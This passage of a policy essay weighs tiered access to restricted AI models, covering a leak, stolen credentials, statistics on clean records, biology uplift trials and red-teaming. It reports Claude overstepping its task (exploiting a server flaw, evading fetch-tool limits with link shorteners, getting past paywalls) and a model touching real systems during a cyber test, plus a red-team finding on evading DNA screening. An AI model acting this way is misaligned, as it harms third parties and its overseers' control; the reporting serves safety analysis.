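Even perfect vetting of applicants wouldn't cover everyone who ends up with access. Once Anthropic approves an organisation, an administrator can add people without a new application. In the Red Team and Specialized tiers, those people must belong to the team named in the application. On Claude's Team plans, Defense Access applies to every user in the organisation, so anyone the employer gives an account also gets Defense Access.

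### The unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview

The best-documented leak of a restricted model is that of Claude Mythos Preview. On 21 April 2026, Bloomberg reported that a small group in a private Discord chat had been using the model since 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* that the group got in partly because one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group had used the model continuously and, according to Bloomberg, still had access when the story came out.

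Anthropic told Bloomberg it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* adds that the company had no evidence of access beyond that vendor's environment or of any effect on its core systems.

The group does not seem to have attacked anybody. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic's Mythos before CISA did* reports, citing Bloomberg, that the group was building simple websites. On that evidence, the incident added little or nothing to the harm side of the formula. But the group's purpose was harmless only by luck, and criminals with the same access would have had two weeks to search for flaws in other people's systems.

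David Lindner, the head of information security at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. His reasoning is sound, but this leak came through an Anthropic contractor, and none of the reports blamed Glasswing's vetted partners. Anthropic had considered two dangers for its biology exemptions, a fraudulent application and a stolen customer key, and this leak was neither.

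The incident is weaker evidence against tiered access than it first appears, because the same leak might have happened without Glasswing. An AI company may need contractors even if it gives a model to no customers. The incident does weaken the visibility argument, which depends on the company knowing who is using its model. Anthropic seems to have learned of the access from somebody else, since its statement referred to a report it had received.

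### Stolen accounts and stricter logins

Criminals have since deliberately sought this kind of access. Anthropic observed groups trying to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted access programmes. One Russian-speaking group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. It also tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, but none of them worked.

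Stolen keys to ordinary models are useful to attackers. In one case, criminals used a victim's key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. In another, a politically motivated hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. A stolen key provides free computing and hides the thief's identity, because the activity appears under the owner's name. A company that doesn't investigate carefully may record the thief's activity as the customer's misuse, or ban the customer.

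Both companies now require members to protect their logins better. OpenAI gave individuals until 1 October 2026 to register a hardware security key, a small physical device they must have with them to log in. Anyone who no longer meets the requirement can lose access, and must then verify their identity again and reapply.

On 15 December, Anthropic will stop allowing API keys in Defense Access, including those that expire after seven days. In the two higher tiers, its console already requires API keys to be turned off, so software must use credentials that expire sooner. The seat limits in those tiers also reduce the number of accounts that could be stolen. Every administrator counts towards the limit, and an organisation that exceeds it loses the programme's access in every workspace until it is back within the limit.

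A seven-day key would have cut the three-week theft to a week at most, if the thief couldn't also steal the replacement. But Anthropic describes malicious programs that stay on a victim's computer and keep collecting new login sessions as the old ones expire. To counter these programs, the company needs to notice the unusual use. The new rules also apply only to customers, so they wouldn't have covered the contractor in April.

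### Vetting the user does not vet the agent

A trustworthy person with a properly secured account can still do damage if the model goes beyond its task. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes Claude doing so while Anthropic was testing it or using it for its own work. The company grouped the cases into four kinds:

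- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to evade the limits on its tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reported that the disclosure prompted a White House directive for AI companies to secure their systems. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal impact and were much less serious than incidents it had reported in July and September. Still, Claude went outside its instructions even though Anthropic's own staff would pass any vetting the company could devise.

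A more serious incident occurred when the UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5. The institute asked the model to retrieve a piece of protected data from a simulated network, with the usual cyber safeguards off and internet access deliberately on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations.

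These conditions resemble those of a penetration tester in a higher tier, who also needs relaxed safeguards and often a live network. The rate of one run in five may not apply to professionals, because it comes from a single type of exercise and they might watch the agent more closely or restrict which systems it could reach. But if Red Team members ran 10,000 sessions a year, one incident per thousand sessions would mean ten incidents annually.

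Such incidents are easier to count than most misuse, because the agent may not be hiding anything and its actions leave a log. Before each session, a member could list the permitted targets, and monitoring software could flag contact with any other system. The company could then publish a rate for each model and tier. It should count these cases separately from deliberate misuse, because better vetting won't reduce them, though a model that stays within its task might.

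### What a clean record can prove

If a company says it has found no abuse in its programme, how reassuring that is depends on how many people had access and for how long.

Let r be the chance that a given user causes an incident in a year, and let n be the number of user-years observed, so that 50 people with access for six months make 25 user-years. If users are independent of one another, the chance of seeing no incident at all is:

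(1 − r)ⁿ

To find the highest risk still reasonably compatible with a clean record, we can ask what value of r would give that record a 5% chance:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When r is small, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, so:

r ≈ 3/n

The rule of three in statistics says that after n user-years without an incident, the yearly risk per user could still be as high as about 3/n. For a pilot with 25 user-years, that limit is 12%. A year without an incident among 1,000 users lowers it to 0.3%, but if the programme then grew to 10,000 users, a risk of 0.3% would mean about 30 incidents a year.

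A clean record can easily be misleading. In the invented programme with two attackers among its 9,483 members, an evaluator who followed 1,000 members chosen at random would have an 80% chance of including neither attacker.

The misuse cases Anthropic reported between December 2025 and August 2026 included only one involving Fable or Mythos-class models. It was a case of illicit distillation, in which someone uses a model's outputs to train another model. If 3,000 people had used Mythos for five months without attacking anybody, those 1,250 user-years would still be consistent with a yearly risk of 0.24% per user, or about seven attackers a year. The finding also doesn't cover most members of the older verification programme, who used Opus and Sonnet models with reduced safeguards.

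The rule assumes every user carries the same independent risk, which isn't true here. One infected computer might expose a whole team's credentials, so 75 people at one firm provide less evidence than 75 people at different firms. The early members were also unusually safe choices, so a clean record at Microsoft and Google is weak evidence about individuals who join later with a photo ID.

Worse, the rule assumes that the company detects every incident. If it detects only a share d of them, a clean record limits the incidents it would have noticed, and the limit on all incidents becomes:

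r ≈ 3/(d × n)

If no incidents are detected over 1,000 user-years but monitoring catches only a quarter of them, the yearly risk per user could be 1.2%, compared with 0.3% if monitoring caught every incident. If nobody knows what share of incidents monitoring catches, the lack of detected incidents sets no useful upper limit on the risk.

A developer can miss incidents even in its own test records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of about 141,000 transcripts found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The search had missed a set of transcripts, in which the company found a fourth case, from January, that August. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

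The first search caught three of the four incidents now known, or 75%. At that detection rate, the limit would rise from 3/n to 4/n. Anthropic already had the transcripts, and the model wasn't running under a stolen identity. Monitoring probably catches a much smaller share of the exploits that members quietly pass to friends.

A company can estimate d by having testers misuse approved accounts and counting how often its monitoring detects the misuse. Even if the monitoring detected all 30 attempts, the rule of three would again allow a miss rate of up to about 10%. Real attackers may also be better than the testers at making their work look legitimate.

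### What the companies disclose

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* gives company-wide enforcement figures. From January to June 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and upheld 42,000 of them. About 11% of appeals succeeded, but most banned users never appealed, so this isn't the share of all bans that were mistakes. The bans also cover all kinds of policy violations, including use from countries Anthropic doesn't serve.

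Anthropic doesn't split these figures by access tier, so outsiders can't tell how many verified security professionals were banned. Anthropic's programme rules allow it to narrow or withdraw a member's access over activity that violates its policies, but they don't include how often it has done so, or the number of applications, rejections, successful reapplications or confirmed cases of abuse. OpenAI's guidance for Daybreak doesn't include any of these numbers either. Both companies mostly publish rules about who can apply, how members must log in and what can lead to them losing access.

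For each tier, a company could publish the number of user-years, applications, rejections and removals, and group confirmed cases of abuse by how they happened. It should also report who discovered each case and how long the misuse had gone on. If outsiders discovered most cases, as seems to have happened with Mythos in April, the company's monitoring would be weak even if there were few cases.

Companies might worry that publishing such figures would help attackers. Details of the checks could help them, but a count of rejected applications wouldn't help anyone pass. Small tiers are harder to report on because even one removal might identify the organisation involved, but the company could combine tiers or delay publication by six months. Anthropic already counts bans and appeals across all its users, so publishing the same two figures for verified members should take little extra work.

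## Where the comparison fails for catastrophic misuse

Catastrophic misuse means deliberate use that could cause mass death, or comparable irreversible damage, in a single event. The main fear is that somebody will use a model to help make a biological weapon. Researchers could judge needle exchanges by counting HIV infections because infections were common, but man-made pandemics are too rare for them to judge access to a biology model the same way.

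AI companies already relax some safeguards in this field. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic concluded that the model could help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing biomedical research can apply for the current Mythos through a Life Sciences Verification Program.

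### The differences from drug policy

Drug harms fall mostly on users, who have to some extent accepted the risk, whereas the victims of a biological attack would not have accepted any. This moral difference is serious, but it doesn't settle the question, because the net harm formula already includes harm to everyone affected. Diverted tablets and stolen exploits also hurt people who never agreed to the programme.

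The rarity of catastrophes matters more, because every outcome the drug studies measured happened often enough to count. Marshall and colleagues could barely detect an effect in Vancouver with 89 deaths near the site. A biology programme will probably have no catastrophes to compare, whether or not it is safe.

Catastrophes also remove the chance to correct a mistake. British Columbia could take five years to require supervised doses because the harm was building up gradually. In a biology tier, the first clear sign of failure might be the catastrophe itself. Closing the tier afterwards wouldn't help, since nobody can take back a method that a member has already learned or passed on. When an exploit leaks, the software's owner can at least release a patch. The nearest equivalent for a virus is a vaccine, which takes far longer to make and distribute.

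The last difference is how much damage one person can do. A patient in British Columbia who sold every tablet could sell only 14 a day. The harm from a pathogen that spreads from person to person has no such limit, so one member among thousands could do more harm than all the others do good. A vetting process that stops 90% of malicious applicants might be good enough for tablets. Whether it is good enough for access to AI models depends on how many applicants are malicious and what they could achieve, and nobody knows either.

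The comparison therefore fails because catastrophic misuse is rare and irreversible, and because one person can do so much damage. Together, these differences rule out the usual defence of a pilot programme, which is that it can start small, monitor the results and stop if they are bad.

### The arithmetic of a rare attack

All the figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose a programme has 10,000 users and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of attempting a mass-casualty attack that they would not have attempted without the model. The chance of at least one attempt in a year is:

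1 − (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

Most attempts would fail. If 1% succeed and each success kills a million people, the expected number of deaths is 10,000 × 0.00001 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 a year. Suppose the other members' research saves 500 lives a year. On average the programme would then cause 500 more deaths a year than it prevents, yet in 99.9% of years it would appear to have saved 500 people and harmed nobody. The programme would easily pass Lenton and Single's more-likely-than-not test.

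If the chance of an attempt is 1 in a million, expected deaths fall to 100 and the programme saves a net 400 lives a year. The conclusion therefore depends on a probability that nobody can observe, and ten or twenty years without an attempt would be consistent with either probability.

A clean record can't show that the risk of catastrophe is low enough either. By the rule of three, it would take about 30,000 programme-years without a catastrophe to show with 95% confidence that a programme's yearly risk is below 1 in 10,000. A hundred similar programmes would need 300 years to build that record, and companies replace their models every few months. Even a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 would mean 100 expected deaths a year per programme if the catastrophe killed a million people.

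Smaller incidents happen more often, but their average is a poor guide to overall losses when those losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that the largest events, though rare, account for much of the total. In the invented figures below, an event that kills ten times as many people is only five times rarer.

| Deaths per event | Average time between events | Average deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 year | 10 |
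| 100 | 5 years | 20 |
| 1,000 | 25 years | 40 |
| 10,000 | 125 years | 80 |
| 100,000 | 625 years | 160 |
| 1,000,000 | 3,125 years | 320 |

The true average is 630 deaths a year, and half of it comes from a kind of event that happens once in 3,125 years. Someone keeping records for 25 years would have a 78% chance of seeing none of the three largest kinds of event. They would typically calculate an average of around 70 deaths a year, a ninth of the true figure. Counting the deaths more carefully wouldn't correct this error.

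### Trials with novices

If evaluators can't count outcomes, they have to study the steps that lead to them. In an uplift trial, they give some people a model and others only the tools they would have had anyway, then compare how well the two groups do on a task related to making a weapon.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience and randomly gave them either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was one that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. The models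 ran without safety classifiers, so the participants given them had roughly the access that a vetted user might get.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The models seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with a model and 55.3% without, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with models also got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

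The trial provides weaker evidence than its size suggests. The planners had expected 18.8% of the internet group to finish the core tasks, but so few did that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

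The models tested are also out of date. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. In the original analysis, 56 people in the model group had asked for the right DNA fragments for one task but only 12 completed it, which suggested that poor laboratory technique was the obstacle. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right fragments with the right method, so the success rate for the laboratory work was up to 41% (12 of 29), not 21%. Much of the failure came from wrong advice from the models, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. They did not rerun the trial, so it is unknown how much a current model would help a novice.

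This matters because many people have been reassured by the idea that misuse requires tacit knowledge, the practical skill that comes from laboratory work and is hard to learn from text. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, still describes it as a substantial barrier and finds that models have helped mainly with digital tasks. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, the SecureBio scientists Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills. The reanalysis supports them up to a point, but 17 of the 29 people who had the right materials and method still failed.

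AI models already help novices a great deal on computer-based biology tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on eight sets of biology problems and found that those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The experiment was small, with 10 people from outside the sciences and 47 with a technical background, and it involved no laboratory work.

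### Trials with trained biologists

A life sciences tier admits people who already have laboratory skills, so novices are the wrong group for judging it. The evidence on skilled people is thinner and comes largely from the AI companies. In April 2026 Anthropic reported a trial in which biologists with doctorates, but no weapons background, had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a difficult virus from synthetic DNA. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure.

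The 12 biologists who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures in their protocols, compared with 6.6 for the ten who used Claude Opus 4.6, and did significantly better than the six who had only the internet. Nobody wrote a protocol that would have worked, and Anthropic had set its level of concern at fewer than 1.8 failures. In an earlier trial, biologists using Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6, better than those using the newer Opus 4.6, which shows how noisy results from such small groups are. Mythos Preview averaged 4.0 alone, so it isn't clear that the biologists' training improved the protocols. Anyone with a correct protocol would still have had to do the laboratory work, which Anthropic says is hard even for experts.

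In a second exercise, ten biologists used the model to plan a catastrophic attack. Expert graders found no plan that was both much improved by the model and likely to succeed. This result is reassuring about Mythos Preview in April, but Anthropic has since released stronger versions.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the Mythos 5.2 system card's description of a newer exercise. One scenario concerned viruses that infect bacteria, and 13 of its 16 participants said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model probably hasn't crossed Anthropic's higher danger threshold, but complains that the company doesn't explain what score would have crossed it. Unless a company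 sets that score in advance, it can always describe the latest increase as modest.

Trial results will also tend to arrive late. A co-author of the Boston trial wrote for METR (2026), a group that tests AI models, that in-depth studies often don't fit into commercial release cycles. That trial ended in August 2025, and its results came out the following February. The BioTIER paper, which proposed the three sets of biology prompts, describes uplift studies as expensive, slow and ethically constrained. A trial that came closer to making a real weapon would also teach its participants more about how to make one.

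### Red-teaming and safety arguments

Red-teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help from a model or break its safeguards, is quicker. In Anthropic's April exercise, over a dozen specialists rated Mythos Preview on a scale from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, which indicates that the model saved an expert meaningful time, and nobody gave it a 4.

A test of OpenAI's newest model showed why red-teaming matters for tiered access in particular. SecureBio asked the model for help getting dangerous sequences past the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). With the biology classifiers off, an early version refused only 2.1% of the requests, although previous models had refused all of them. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every request. Versions with the full public safeguards had refused throughout, so the weakness would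 have mattered most to someone who got round the classifiers, or to a trusted user for whom OpenAI had switched them off.

SecureBio found this within days of getting access, and had 18 days in total before its final report. Red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists, but when it finds nothing, the testers may have been unlucky or less skilled than an attacker. It also cannot show how many people want to attack.

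A safety case is a structured argument that a model is safe enough. It breaks that conclusion into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) shows how a developer could do this with numbers. The developer estimates the existing risk without the model and the risk if it released the model without safeguards, then lowers the second estimate to account for the safeguards. Subtracting the existing risk from the result gives the risk that the release adds. For a less restricted tier, the developer would have to redo the calculation with that tier's weaker safeguards.

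This is the right comparison because it counts only additional harm, but for a catastrophe several of the inputs are guesses. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes an argument of this kind about models that act against their developers' intentions. One of its claims is that "threat modeling is sufficient", meaning that the company has thought of the dangers that matter, which no experiment can establish.

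An argument also can't be more reliable than the people who wrote it. Suppose the estimated yearly risk in a safety case is 1 in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the case contains a serious mistake, in which case the true risk is 5%. The overall risk is then about 0.01 × 0.05, or 1 in 2,000. Refining the original estimate would hardly change that figure, but outside review might, because it makes a serious mistake less likely.

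That review is currently improvised. SecureBio's *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment* reports that in June the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from its model, after concerns about the safeguards had spread through informal talks. SecureBio fears a similar response if a model becomes dangerous in biology, where officials would understand the danger less well.

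### Laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens

The United States already runs a programme that gives trusted people access to "select agents", which are pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten people, animals or crops. Some could kill very many people, and laboratories must register before they can hold any of them. This programme is a better precedent than needle exchange because it is based on the assumption that access is dangerous but some people need it anyway. Executive Order 13546 (reproduced by CustomsMobile) requires security that matches the risk of misuse while limiting the harm to legitimate research.

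Workers need to pass a federal background check called a security risk assessment. In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program had 8,902 active assessments, denied access to 18 people and carried out 196 inspections. According to *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions*, the programme can stop all of a laboratory's work with select agents and refer the case to outside agencies if a violation presents an imminent danger.

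Laboratories must also report anything that goes missing or gets out. In 2024 they reported no thefts and nine losses. Eight of the losses turned out to be errors in the records, and in the other case the laboratory recovered the missing material. They also reported 273 releases, none of which made anybody ill or spread outside a laboratory. HHS and USDA, the departments that run the programme, received only 83 reports of all kinds between February 2003 and the end of 2006. Fuller reporting may explain much of the increase, and departments that learn of hundreds of harmless mistakes have a better chance of preventing a serious one.

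AI companies could adopt most of the safeguards that pathogen laboratories use, including outside inspectors and a duty to report near misses, but not the inventory. A laboratory can check whether a vial is missing, although this may not catch a thief who takes a small sample and grows more. An AI company can't detect a copied method this way, because nothing goes missing.

The programme's figures don't prove that a catastrophe is very unlikely either. If 8,902 people had access for a year and none stole anything, the yearly risk of theft could still be as high as about 1 in 3,000 per person. It would take about 34 such years to bring that limit down to the 1 in 100,000 in the example above.

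### What the anthrax letters show about vetting

In the autumn of 2001 somebody posted anthrax spores to American politicians and news organisations. The letters killed five people and sickened 17. In 2010 the Justice Department and the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who researched anthrax for the US Army, had acted alone.

Ivins never stood trial. The Lawrence Journal-World's *FBI closes book on 2001 anthrax killings* reports that he denied involvement and killed himself in 2008 as prosecutors prepared to indict him. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences later found that the scientific evidence alone couldn't establish where the anthrax came from. The Justice Department replied that its conclusion rested on the whole investigation.

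If the FBI was right, the attacker was the kind of person a biodefence tier would admit, with real expertise, an employer and a good reason for access. The current select agent rules took effect in February 2003, after the attack, so the case doesn't show that they fail. But checks on identity and employment would not have excluded him, because both were genuine. According to FBI documents described by Newsday, he was troubled and his career was close to failure when the letters were sent. Such pressure can develop long after someone has been approved.

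Monitoring might have done better. Federal Times' *FBI closes file on anthrax mailings; says Ivins acted alone* (2010) reports that investigators found Ivins had worked alone late at night and at weekends just before the possible mailing dates, more than he ever had before. But the pattern became suspicious only afterwards. If 1% of today's 8,902 cleared people changed their hours similarly in a given year, 89 would need investigating, and probably none would be planning an attack. A rule against working alone with the most dangerous material wouldn't require guessing who is dangerous. The AI equivalent would be to require a second person to approve each session in the riskiest tier.

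AI companies have already had users whose purpose they couldn't determine. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* describes scientists who bypassed Anthropic's regional restrictions and hid what their research was for. One had asked for help in May with a grant application for experiments on the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, adds that the research aimed to make the virus better at spreading and evading immunity. Such work can lead to vaccines, and Anthropic banned the accounts without being sure of the scientists' aims. According to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, Anthropic said that attackers use this ambiguity for "plausible deniability". A scientist with genuine credentials can use the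 same ambiguity inside a vetted programme.

### The case for access

The best argument for a biology tier is that refusal can also be catastrophic. OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind to vetted developers and US government partners for work against biological threats. Its *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* argues that people who prevent, detect and respond to such threats need tools as powerful as the threats. A natural pandemic could kill millions, so a model that speeds up vaccine development could save more people than a leak is expected to kill.

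Suppose the yearly chance of a pandemic that kills 10 million people is 2%, and access to the model would cut the deaths by 1%. The expected benefit is 2,000 lives a year, twice the expected loss in the earlier example. These numbers are also invented, and small changes would reverse the result. The benefit is as heavy-tailed as the harm, so a programme that has never shortened a pandemic may still be worth having. Anyone who refuses access because of guesses about rare attacks must also count similar guesses about pandemics in favour of allowing it.

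Researchers can get better evidence about the benefits than about the harms, because they can test a vaccine candidate openly but can't test a weapon. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that 35.1% of the proteins Mythos Preview designed for single targets were hits. That result is useful for medicine, but it doesn't show how much sooner a vaccine would reach patients, because a model may not shorten trials or manufacturing.

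The reply from biodefence justifies a small tier much better than a large one, because the risk grows with every person admitted, while a few hundred teams may do most of the work on vaccines and detection. In the example, cutting the programme from 10,000 users to 500 would lower the expected deaths from 1,000 a year to 50. If those 500 users provided even half of the benefit, the programme would save about 1,000 lives a year, against 50 expected deaths.

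A tier can also be limited by subject. BioTIER would keep its most dangerous topics closed even to verified scientists. Companies have to keep checking such limits, because a model's refusals can change after release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) found that one Anthropic model's score for answering harmless prompts rose from about 37% to 57% in early November.

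Supervision is harder than it was for prescribed heroin, because a scientist leaves with whatever they have learned. A company could have its own staff run the model for an outside team and check the results before handing them over. This would slow the work, and the staff would need to recognise a dangerous result, but one person could no longer get a dangerous method from the model without anyone else seeing it.

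Others reply that similar capabilities will reach open-weight models anyway. Some substitution is happening. Fox Business reports that the researchers Anthropic blocked were using a platform that automatically sent rejected requests to another AI model. If an attacker could get nine-tenths of the help elsewhere, access would add only 100 of the 1,000 expected deaths. But if defenders could get the same share of their help elsewhere, access would save only 200 lives instead of 2,000. Substitution would then reduce the harm and the benefit in the same proportion, which doesn't settle whether access is justified.

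The argument that a leak would add little to what open-weight models already offer fails altogether if the closed model can do something decisive that they can't. Open-weight models trail closed ones by some months on hacking, and the gap in biology may be different. If a closed model first becomes able to guide a trained biologist past the last critical failures during that gap, a leak then would do far more damage than the average gap suggests. A company that relies on this argument should test the best open-weight model on the same biology tasks as its own model.

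### Severe cyberattacks

A severe cyberattack falls between ordinary crime and a pandemic. Most kinds of computer break-in happen often enough to be counted, and victims can usually restore their systems from backups and install a patch. An attack that shut down many hospitals or a power grid at once would be rare and could kill people. Losses from such attacks would also be heavy-tailed, since the same flaw may exist in thousands of places.

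Evidence about cyberattacks can be better than evidence about biological ones. Testers can check whether a model can complete an entire attack on a simulated network, as the British and American institutes did with their 32-step exercise. Nobody could responsibly run the equivalent test with a pandemic virus. But a simulation can't show how far an attack would spread through real hospitals or how many people are willing to try one. According to Ortutay, Anthropic said in September that even lone individuals can now create threats that would have been impossible a year earlier, so evaluators can't count only well-funded groups.

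For Anthropic's Defense Access and most penetration testing, evaluators can reasonably use harm reduction methods and count both the harm and the protection. Specialized Access, which covers attacks on power grids and payment systems, should also require uplift tests and an outside review of the safety case before it opens. Anthropic already seems to treat that tier differently, since it limits access to 25 users and the government helps review applications. The boundary between the tiers is imperfect, because an exploit written under the middle tier for an office network may work just as well on a hospital's.

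## Deciding whether to open, widen, narrow or close a tier

Harm reduction methods work for some kinds of request and not for others, so a company can't settle the matter with one decision about a whole model. It has to decide access for one kind of request at a time, which it could do in five steps:

1. Name the harm that the tier should reduce, and the comparator.
2. Sort the requests by the worst outcome that one member could credibly cause with the answers.
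3. Where that outcome is bounded, admit a small group first and require outcome data before admitting more people.
4. Where it is unbounded, require evidence before admitting anyone, and refuse any request that only a clean track record could justify.
5. Write down before the launch which results will widen, narrow or close the tier.

An outcome is bounded if the company can put a credible ceiling on the damage and the tier's benefits would make up for damage at that ceiling.

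| Request | Worst credible outcome | Needed before access |
|---|---|---|
| Checking whether a reported flaw is real | A break-in at one company | Vetting, then a small start |
| Writing an exploit for an office network | Extortion of several organisations | Vetting, limits on targets, then a small start |
| A clinician's question about a lethal dose | One or a few deaths | Tests of accuracy, then a small start |
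| Attacking a power grid's control systems | A long blackout that kills people | Uplift tests and outside review |
| Detailed virus engineering methods | A pandemic | Uplift tests with trained biologists and outside review |
| How to obtain a dangerous live pathogen | A pandemic | Refuse, except for specially vetted safety testers |

Honest testers probably send most of the requests about power grids, as they do for office networks. That makes an attack less likely but doesn't reduce the damage the worst attack could do.

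Sorting requests is useful only if the company can open one kind and keep another closed. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a way to do this inside a single model, by training it so that knowledge of risky subjects can be separated from general knowledge. The researchers tested it on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A developer could then give a security tester a model without the virology knowledge, which is safer than one that has it but refuses to discuss it. The largest model tested had 5 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. "Virology" is also too broad for a biology tier, which has to separate some virology questions from others.

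### Fixing the thresholds in advance

For bounded harms, the company can work out how much misuse would cancel the benefit. Suppose, using invented figures, that each member prevents $3,000 in losses a year and the average incident of misuse or leakage costs $1 million. The tier would then break even at three incidents a year per 1,000 members.

Now suppose the company has observed 2,000 user-years and its monitoring catches half of all incidents. A tier exactly at break-even would have had about six incidents, of which the company would have detected three. By chance, such a tier would show no detected incidents about 5% of the time, and seven or more about 3% of the time. That gives three possible results:

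| Incidents detected | Likely effect of the tier | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | Net benefit | Widen |
| One to six | Could be either | Depends on who bears the burden of proof |
| Seven or more | Net harm | Narrow or close |

A count treats all incidents alike, so the company also needs a rule about severity. If one incident does more damage than the company had thought possible for that kind of request, the company has put those requests in the wrong group and should suspend access, whatever the count.

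A company can have good reason to close a tier that nobody has misused. If members fix no more flaws than similar teams on the waiting list, the extra access adds risk without any benefit. But once anyone can download an open-weight model that provides equally capable help, vetting keeps little from attackers, and the company might as well answer those requests for everybody.

A small pilot gathers evidence so slowly that some of it goes out of date. With 500 members, it would need four years to reach 2,000 user-years, and by then the company would have replaced the model many times. Some of the evidence would still be valid, because a weak identity check or a careless login rule fails the same way with any model. The damage per incident and the rate of accidents by AI agents depend on the model, so the company would have to measure both again for each major release.

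The government's June 2026 order against Anthropic's models shows what happens without such rules. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticised the order because it was not based on formal testing or an agreed threshold, and because it disrupted customers already using the models. Advance rules should also bind the company to widen a tier that passes its test, since needle exchanges passed theirs in 1998 and still got no federal money.

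### The burden of proof

With one to six detected incidents, the decision depends on who bears the burden of proof. The tier stays open if critics have to show that it does harm, but it can't grow and may have to shrink if the company has to show that it doesn't.

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary about open-weight models, puts the burden on those who want restrictions. It would permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only for an unacceptable risk that nobody can reduce more easily. It argues that a risk estimate includes a degree of confidence as well as a probability and a size, and that confidence in the estimates for frontier AI is low. It also argues that restrictions do harm by leaving everyone dependent on a few companies, and that others, such as the firms that sell synthetic DNA, can block an attack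 later on.

The commentary said in August 2025 that the best models gave bad actors "only negligible advantages". That premise is now out of date, because a year later Anthropic judged that one of its models could help someone with a basic technical background make a known biological or chemical weapon.

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, argue for nearly the opposite rule, under which access shrinks as a system becomes more capable. They propose three tiers, for learning, exploration and frontier work. A system gets a score from 1 to 3 for its capability (C), its autonomy (A), the consequences of failure in its field (D), and its intended use and safety record (S). Its tier is the highest of the four:

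T = max{T(C), T(A), T(D), T(S)}

A moderately capable model that works unsupervised for long periods could fall into the most restricted tier because of its autonomy alone. A regulator then decides how much risk it will tolerate and allows the widest access that stays within that limit.

This calculation leaves out the harm that access prevents. Two systems with the same risk would get the same access, even if one helped save thousands of lives and the other saved nobody. Of the terms in the net harm formula, Toh and Jain count misuse and leakage but not the two benefits. AI Frontiers counts the benefits, but counts a harm only when there is good evidence for it.

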